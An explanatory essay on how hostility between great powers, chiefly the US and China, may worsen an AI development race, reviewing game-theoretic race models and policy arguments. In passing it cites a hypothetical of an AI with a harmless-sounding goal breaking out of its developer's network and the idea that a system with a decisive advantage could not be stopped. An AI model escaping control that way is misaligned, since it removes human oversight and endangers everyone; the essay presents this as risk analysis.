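# Rivalry between nations as a cause of AI risk, and the case for keeping international relations friendly

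## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI race is a contest in which each side hurries to build more capable AI because it fears the other will get there first. Since about 2010, philosophers, economists and policy researchers have worried about such a race between hostile great powers, usually with the United States and China in mind. Making a very capable AI system safe takes time, and they worry that a government that fears its rival's success may decide it has no time to spare. If they are right, diplomacy, trade and anything else that keeps the great powers on good terms also lower the risk from AI, even when they don't address AI directly.

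Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could bring great power and great danger. Whoever has it first may gain a large military and economic lead, and a faulty system could do enormous harm to everyone, its builders included.
2. Governments that fear each other each want to have it first, or at least not to have it second.
3. Haste and secrecy reduce care. Developers cut their testing short, and they keep what they learn about safety from the other side.
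4. So better relations reduce the danger. Leaders who mind less about coming second have less reason to hurry and more reason to talk.

The power in question usually comes from *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. An example would be a system that could outdo every research institute in the world at designing drugs, weapons and its own successors. The danger is usually *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the example of a system with a harmless-sounding goal, such as maximizing mathematical understanding, that might break out of its developer's computer network to pursue the goal with less interference. His example appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,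 a collection of papers commissioned by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

An AI system that nobody can stop threatens the country that wins the race to build it as well as the loser, unlike a working nuclear missile, which threatens the enemy. Proponents of the argument therefore think a race could be foolish for both sides, and hope that rivals might see this.

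### Early statements

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asked what might prevent human-level AI from leading quickly to far more intelligent AI. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people might choose not to build it. A footnote reports a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the military would try to prevent such AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. On this reasoning, AI beyond the human level (AI+) would carry risks for the United States, but "the risks of Chinese AI+ (say) would be far greater."

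This was one conversation with people who did not set policy, so it is weak evidence about governments. Still, it shows how much of the reasoning depends on who the foreign power is. Few cadets would have said the same about Canadian AI. Chalmers added in the main text that competitive forces might lead developers to ignore safety constraints, and listed those forces as "financial, intellectual, or military", so rivalry between states was only part of the worry even then. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, took up the military part, arguing that states have an incentive to pursue even very dangerous research if a lead in AI may turn into overwhelming military advantage.

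Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics, made relations between states the center of the argument in December 2013, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). Tomasik named three harms that hostility could do:

- *Risk-taking.* Each side skimps on safety to improve its odds of winning, an idea Tomasik took from a formal model of the race.
- *Hostile motives.* Countries at odds are more inclined to build AI as a weapon, and the winner is less inclined to give the loser's people any say in what the AI is for.
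- *Errors of judgment.* Governments may botch the work because they fail to see the risks. In the discussion under the original forum version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one reply called this the main point: the chance of botching rises when developers are short of time.

Some of the essay's remedies are the usual tools of arms control: better treaties against proliferation, better verification (ways for one side to check that another is keeping an agreement) and stronger international institutions. Others are broader, such as trade, democracy and, in the long run, some form of global governance. The most revealing remedy is moral tolerance. Tomasik wrote that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in having the race. In the formal model that Tomasik drew on, *enmity* is how much one side loses if the other succeeds first, from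 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Tomasik also worried about making the argument at all, because a friend had pointed out that hearing about AI races might lead governments to start one sooner. Tomasik's gut feeling was that the risk was small, because super-powerful AI already appeared in popular films and governments could not design verification for a technology they had not thought about. If that judgment proved wrong, advocates could still promote international cooperation without giving the reason.

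The following year the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the subject in chapter 14 of a book on what superintelligence might do and how people might control it. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that a "race dynamic" can arise when several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal. All of them may then give up safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from the conflict itself, more sharing of ideas about safety, and a fairer division of the gains. Bostrom thought it best to start early, while nobody knows who will profit most from an agreement, but early on hardly anyone thinks the matter is important. So for the time being he proposed only the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals.

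Tomasik, who revised the 2013 essay until 2016, raised a fair objection to the point about sharing. Rival teams that keep their safety ideas secret also keep their capability ideas secret. Secrecy would then make AI both less safe and slower to arrive, and Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger. Hostility therefore need not speed up every part of AI development.

### Words for mutual fear

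A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes to defend itself look like threats to another, which responds in kind. If the United States builds an AI system to find security flaws in its own computer networks, Chinese officials will notice that it can also find flaws in theirs. Drawing on Robert Jervis's classic 1978 account, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AI makes the dilemma worse, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in private code and data.

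Contrary to the usual argument, Kreps then concludes that if uncertainty makes states miscalculate, a long, opaque approach to advanced AI is dangerous, and a faster one that rivals could observe might be safer. This assumes that governments can follow each other's progress moderately well. Kreps concedes that a state that is open about its work may be at a disadvantage if its rival stays secret, and hostile states are the most likely to stay secret. So even the case for moving faster seems to require some trust between rivals.

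Two simple games help show what trust can and can't do. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In the forum discussion of Tomasik's essay, the economist James Miller illustrated this with a fictional US president who considers proposing that America and China monitor each other's AI programs, realizes that each would show the other a fake program while continuing the real one in secret, and orders the generals to proceed quickly. In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each holds back only if it expects the other to. For example, two governments might both believe that a rushed system could destroy them, and each might go slowly as long as it thinks the other is doing so.

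The numbers below are invented. They give the payoff to one government, and higher is better.

| Game | Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 2 | 1 |

The trust dilemma differs from the prisoner's dilemma in only one payoff. Racing against a careful rival yields 2 instead of 4, because a system built in a hurry may escape its builder's control. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, care in the trust dilemma has an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is higher than the 3*p* from care at every value of *p*.

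So reassurance works in only one of the two games. A government that sees itself in a prisoner's dilemma will race even against a rival it trusts completely, unless the payoffs change. One reply in the forum discussion suggested changing them through repeated dealings, penalties for breaking an agreement, and a more international outlook among the public, so that people mind less who wins. Friendly relations could in principle help with all three, but changing the payoffs is harder than building confidence. Which game governments are in depends largely on how dangerous their leaders believe a rushed AI would be.

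The stakes also depend on whether a lead lasts. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power so great that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A country whose AI could disable every other country's missiles and computers before anyone responded would have one. If leaders expect the winner to gain this advantage, they will see second place as permanent and accept much more risk to avoid it. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, also applies the term to AI systems themselves, and writes that any attempt to stop a system with such an advantage will fail.

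### Three kinds of competition

People use "AI race" to mean at least three things. An *arms race* is a contest in weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. A *technology race* is a contest in a general capability, such as AI that can do most scientific work, which has military uses among many others. *Commercial competition* is a contest between companies, even ones in the same city, for customers and investors. The editors of the RAND and Perry World House collection did not ask for a particular definition of racing, and they note that their authors, who are specialists, do not share one.

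These differences matter because they call for different remedies. Two governments can agree to limit a weapon if each can check on the other. A general capability is much harder to limit without also giving up its uses in medicine and industry. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would not stop American companies from racing each other. Brundage wrote in a 2015 comment, printed in *Superintelligence 28* beside its summary of Bostrom, that arms races can come from market competition, national security programs or both, and that a simple model of racing teams may fit none of these cases well. Brundage also doubted that safety always slows development, since customers may reward companies whose products they can trust.

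Ten years later Brundage was more worried, and the evidence was mostly about companies. Outside testers, who had sometimes had many months to examine a new model, now had days or weeks. Brundage allows that some of this came from better-organized testing, but companies kept releasing models with faults they knew of or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This is decent evidence that competition reduces care, but we can learn very little from it about hostility between nations, since the three companies were competing mainly with one another and under governments friendly to each other.

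### The contestants at the end of 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and the food-delivery firm Meituan. It is especially strong in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

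How far the Chinese companies are behind depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 every frontier model was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), an evaluation by a US government testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. For open-weight models in general, Epoch AI measured an average lag of only four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap looks wider on hacking skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was significantly below the most recent frontier models. The American lead is real, but at several months it is small enough that either side could imagine it disappearing.

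Tomasik expected that governments would eventually take over AI projects for reasons of national security, and quoted Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, saying much the same. Companies still build the leading models, but governments have power over the chips, energy and legal permission they need. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule on chips while American AI companies clamped down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The US government's power over chips has limits, though, since Gul reports that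 Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

It is also unclear whether the two countries have the same goal. Gul contrasts American attempts to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, with China's focus on practical uses and on spreading AI through the economy. If Gul is right, the United States may be the only one committed to a race to superintelligence. The fear of a race would still be dangerous, because believing that the other side is racing is enough to create a security dilemma.

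### What has to be true

The case for friendly relations as a way to reduce AI risk rests on three claims, and each could fail separately.

One claim in the argument is that hostility between nations worsens the race to develop AI. But developers might hurry just as much under commercial pressure alone, in which case peace between governments would barely reduce the danger. Testing the claim requires working out how much fear of a foreign rival adds to the speed companies would choose anyway.

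The argument also assumes that policy can affect hostility. Governments may be hostile because their interests clash, and exchanges or summit meetings may do little about that. The record of formal agreements isn't encouraging either. Tomasik quotes the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to make.

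The argument's last claim is that the effect is large enough to matter, given what else people could do with the same money and effort. Tomasik thought that world peace already had plenty of supporters, so there was no reason to expect easy gains, and that direct technical research on AI safety probably had higher expected value. Tomasik recommended international cooperation chiefly to donors who did not want to fund that research.

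## Why hostility between rivals lowers safety: the basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the claim that hostility makes an AI race more dangerous into a mathematical model. Tomasik drew on this model, and several later ones extend it. It covers only how much safety rational teams will give up to finish first.

### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams, which could be companies or governments, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for things like talent, money and computing power. It is random, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

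The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and safety 0.7, and another has capability 0.6 and safety 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the weaker team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.7.

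*μ* sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team adds only 1 point to its score by giving up safety entirely. If *μ* is 10, two teams typically differ in capability by about three points, so reducing safety rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the one that takes the most risk wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

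### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. This assumption had some basis in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All the teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

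- *Gain.* Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Whenever this turns a rival's win into its own, its expected payoff rises from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, which is a gain of *se*. The cut is therefore worth *εse*/*μ*.
- *Cost.* The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. The cut therefore costs *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

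*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or 1 if that figure is above 1. Enmity appears only in the gain. A team that would be just as happy with a rival's success has nothing to win by overtaking it, so it has no reason to cut corners.

With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Lowering enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 1 and removes the risk.

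### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. Strong teams can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, while weak teams can hope to win only by neglecting safety. The equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at enmity 1 this is *x*/2, so a team with capability 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45. When *μ* = 1, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of two thirds, so the winner's safety level averages one third and the risk of disaster is 0.67.

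If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, divided by enmity:

*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up, or laggard, must drop to *s* − *Δ* to draw level. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ* to the laggard, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains by overtaking if *se* is greater than *Δ*. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. With a lead (*Δ*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. At enmity 0.5 the risk is 60 percent, and at 0.2 or less it is zero.

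The table gives the average risk of disaster for *μ* = 1, calculated from these formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

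The same small reduction in enmity lowers the risk less between bitter enemies than between near-friends, though. For two teams that know each other's capability, with *μ* = 1, the formula for the risk simplifies to *e* − *e*²/3. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.9 then reduces the risk by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it by 0.09.

Friendship also isn't always enough. If teams know only their own capability, the risk is still about 0.33 as enmity approaches zero, because a middling team that was more careful would sometimes lose to a weaker team that takes even less care. To lower the risk further, friendly rivals would also have to tell each other how capable they are or agree on a minimum level of safety.

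### More rivals and more information

Extra teams usually raise the risk. A team that expects to win one race in five has less to lose from a faulty AI than a team that expects to win one in two, because a fault in its own AI matters only if it wins. When capabilities are public, extra teams also tend to put the runner-up closer to the leader. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. At *μ* = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

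Even if governments became friendlier, the part of the risk that comes from the number of competitors would remain unless companies merged or governments put them under common rules.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can raise the risk. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it mostly refrains, while knowledge gives some teams a reason to gamble. Public knowledge can be the worst case between bitter enemies. With two teams, enmity 1 and *μ* = 4, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 8 percent if each knows only its own, and 23 percent if each knows both. If capabilities are private, a reckless winner is likely only when both teams happen to be weak, but if they are public, it is enough for the teams to be close in capability.

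The American lead over China is small and publicly known, so the present contest looks more like the public case with a narrow lead, in which the leader takes few safety precautions unless enmity is low. More secrecy would be an awkward remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, it hinders trust, which rivals need to reach any agreement.

### Testing the assumptions

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds that the model's results can guide policy if they also hold in more realistic models. Four of the model's simplifications matter most for relations between states.

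In the model, the race has one winner and everybody else stops. In reality, a country that came second might finish its own system a few months later, creating another risk of disaster. The winner may also gain less than the model implies. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people who favor racing overstate this gain. If they are right, coming second is less bad, which has the same effect in the formulas as lower enmity.

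Each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas governments can watch a rival and change course. Models that allow this give different results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two tied rivals may both pause for a time, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that even an enormous shared disaster won't deter rivals once the race is under way.

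Some safety work probably doesn't slow development, although the basic race model assumes that all of it does. An AI that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, and generals would want one too, so teams would do that part of the work however much they disliked each other. Enmity matters for precautions that only cause delay, such as months of extra testing. Safety measures that cause less delay may not solve the problem, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

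Finally, the model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity. If they don't, then in the public case *e* is the laggard's enmity and the leader's own feelings don't matter, because the rule *s* = *Δ*/*e* came entirely from the laggard's decision. If the United States is ahead, how cautious it can be depends on how much Chinese leaders dread an American success. American leaders could allow themselves more caution by making their success less frightening, for example with a believable promise to share the benefits. Warmer American feelings toward China would help only if Chinese leaders noticed and believed in them.

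### Could enmity rise above 1?

Armstrong and colleagues mention that some teams might hate each other so much that enmity exceeds 1, but they don't analyze that case. In their no-information formula, two teams with *μ* = 1 would run a risk of 0.75 at an enmity of 2, compared with 0.50 at an enmity of 1.

The change in motives may be worse than the change in the number. When hostility is below 1, the losing side still hopes the winner's AI works, but above 1 it would prefer the AI to fail. It would then have a reason to sabotage the winner's precautions and no reason to share its own safety research.

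War is the most likely way to get there, and the Cold War offers some evidence. In October 1962, Fidel Castro expected an American attack on Cuba within days. He wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that an invasion would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever", however "harsh and terrible the solution". The passage reads as a call for a Soviet nuclear strike. Castro may have hoped that the Soviet Union would survive such a war, but Cuba itself would have been unlikely to.

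Some ordinary people felt the same way. In a Gallup poll reported in Time magazine during the Berlin crisis, 21 percent of Britons chose nuclear war over Communist rule, 31 percent preferred to be "Red", and 48 percent refused to answer. Only 3 percent thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war, so most of the 21 percent can't have expected to survive the war they chose. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about American civil defense, says 82 percent of Americans chose war in 1961. Such a large gap between two allies suggests that the answers depended heavily on how pollsters worded the question.

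People can give an opinion in a poll without having to act on it, and Khrushchev did not take Castro's advice. Still, a government that expects to be conquered may well come to prefer a disaster for everyone, and it's hard to imagine a government feeling that way about losing to a trading partner. In this model, then, preventing war between AI powers matters even if their relations otherwise stay cold.

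### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning. The effect of a small lead depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, *m*. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds.

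The warning about information is weaker when luck plays a larger part in the race. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Decisiveness tends to be low early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and to rise as the goal becomes clearer. Rivals who want to exchange information about their progress would therefore do better to start early.

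Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never makes states more careful, whatever they know about each other. In highly decisive races, the risk rises steeply while enmity is still low and then levels off. Two governments on tolerable terms could therefore already be close to the maximum risk, and diplomacy that only improved relations from bad to mediocre might do little to reduce it.

The model can also count the loser's precautions, which would matter if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If no one knows anyone's capability and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the formula for equilibrium safety gives a value half as high at enmity 1, and a quarter lower at enmity 0.5, as when only the winner's precautions matter. Good relations are therefore more valuable in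 such a race than in one where only the winner can cause harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two sources. The first is existing rivalry between states, and diplomacy mainly affects this one. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if the other country building one had been Britain, not Germany. The second is the technology itself, which may bring so much power that any state would hate to come second. Even bitter rivals take few safety risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because losing that race does them little harm. If leaders expect AI to decide who dominates the world, much of the enmity may remain despite friendly diplomacy.

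Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with four historical cases, including the race to build long-range missiles and the Space Race. They chose one to illustrate each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it.

### A rivalry coefficient without a disaster

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a much shorter formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. Alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, slows capability. They conclude that each country will cut alignment to the lowest workable level, because a country that pauses loses security if its rival carries on.

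The coefficient matters less than its name suggests. A country that slows down gives up the same amount of its own capability whatever *ψ* is, so in this formula it would race even if *ψ* were zero, meaning no rivalry. *ψ* changes only the value of slowing down together. If both countries give up one unit of capability, each one's security changes by *ψ* − 1, so both gain only when *ψ* is above 1. The formula also has no term for a disaster, so it includes no danger to weigh against speed. Catalini and colleagues have in effect assumed the race, so their model is poor evidence that hostility causes it.

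### Fear of the rival against fear of the machine

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) centers its model on the risk of catastrophe. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*, where *C* can be as large as leaders believe the harm to be. *W*, the winner's advantage, covers hostility as well as the military value of coming first.

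The 2013 model can already represent a catastrophe worse than defeat, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from it. Only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect a state's choice, so one can add *C* to each payoff and divide by 1 + *C*. A catastrophe is then worth 0, a win 1 and a loss 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*), so *W*/(1 + *C*) is the enmity term. If defeat would deprive a state of everything it hoped to gain, *W* = 1, and enmity is 1 when *C* is 0, 0.5 when *C* is 1, and 0.2 when *C* is 4. Leaders who become more afraid of the AI will therefore take more care, even if they hate their rival as much as ever.

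For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Better relations could therefore turn a certain race into a trust dilemma, or a trust dilemma into a secure pause, even if leaders don't change their view of how dangerous AI is.

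A large gap in capability can also lead to a race. The frontrunner has enough of a lead to pause, but the laggard may race because it sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. When both states pause in this model, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. That makes pausing here much more attractive than a moratorium under which nobody gets one.

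## When rivals hold back out of self-interest

A government that expects to do better by holding back can do so without liking its rival or signing an agreement. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China would both have this reason not to race to build superintelligence. They start from two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. If both are true, they argue, racing is too dangerous to be worth it.

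One danger is war, since a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to attack first. Another is loss of control, because rivals could match gradual progress, so only a very sudden leap would give one state a decisive advantage, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to test methods of control. A third is a coup, which would be easier because the few people in charge of the AI system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. This last danger may not deter anyone, because a leader who expects to be in charge of the system might welcome it.

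Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence poses a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its cautious rival gets 0. (In the cells of their printed table where only one side races, the payoffs match their text only if the column player's is listed first.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be good enough, as Katzke and Futerman say. But the threshold is this low because their example makes holding back alone only slightly worse than both sides racing. If holding back alone were worth −10, the government would need to be 58 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

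### Which beliefs turn one game into the other

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a general formula that produces both games. The country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a careful country facing a hurried one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half.

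The table uses invented values: *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. It shows one country's expected payoff.

| Game | Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1) | Be careful | 6 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1) | Hurry | 7 | 5 |
| Trust dilemma (*c* = 4) | Be careful | 6 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma (*c* = 4) | Hurry | 4 | 2 |

Hurrying raises a country's chance of winning by 0.25, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the reward for hurrying is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 2 and a trust dilemma if it is more. In the trust dilemma, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival's chance of being careful is above 2/*c*. This threshold is 50 percent when *c* is 4 and 25 percent when *c* is 8.

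If friendlier relations raised *B* from 2 to 6, the reward for hurrying would fall to 1, and countries that put *c* at 1.5 would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma.

A race is still possible, however large *c* is. The assumption is that one reckless country is enough to cause the full danger, so once the rival hurries, a country incurs *c* whatever it does and gains nothing by being careful.

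*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, compares racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If victory has value *W* and disaster does harm *D*, being the only one to build superintelligence is worse than nobody building it once the probability of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

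The essay answers Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. In the essay's model, however, the probability of disaster needed to justify restraint reaches 50 percent only for someone who thinks disaster is no worse than victory is good.

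Fear of defeat raises the amount of trust that restraint requires, though it doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the probability of disaster is 20 percent and disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. In the essay's model, if defeat is as bad as victory is good, a government should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If defeat is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure. Two bitter enemies could therefore race even in a trust dilemma.

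The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" in a close race because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Showing that the game is a trust dilemma only partly answers this objection. In a trust dilemma, a country isn't tempted to cheat a rival it knows is holding back, but it may still fear that the rival is about to cheat.

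### When each side can respond

In all these games each side chooses once. Rivals that can respond to each other also have a way to punish haste.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. Both countries are careful until one hurries, and then both hurry for good. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table, and suppose that in each round before AGI arrives a country earns 1 if both are careful, 0.8 if both hurry and 1.5 if it hurries alone. Restraint then lasts if the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below about 43 percent. Above that, the race is likely to end too soon for the threat of punishment to deter hurrying. Repetition can therefore make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it works least well near the end of the race, when the systems are most dangerous. Root (2026) also concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies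 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks that build up during a race could create conditions for cooperation.

Some company leaders already talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

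*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the same two economists, examines when companies would slow down without one. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Each company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster arrives and permanently ends their profits.

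A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate *β* with its rival's. If both companies race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both practice *pacing*, deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up, they move along the threshold at speed *g*. Their profits then grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they run no risk.

Pacing together therefore gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard above the threshold is constant and at least that large, pacing together is at least as good as racing together. With *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so giving up five percentage points of annual profit growth is worth it to avoid a hazard of at least 5 percent a year.

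That both companies would gain from pacing doesn't mean that they will pace. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because it loses its own growth and gets no relief from its rival's. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds this higher figure. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, it is 0.15, and there are three regions:

| Hazard per year | Possible equilibrium |
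|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other, as in a trust dilemma. These results assume that companies respond only to the current state of the race, but letting them threaten to race forever after any breach doesn't lower the 0.05 cutoff for permanent pacing.

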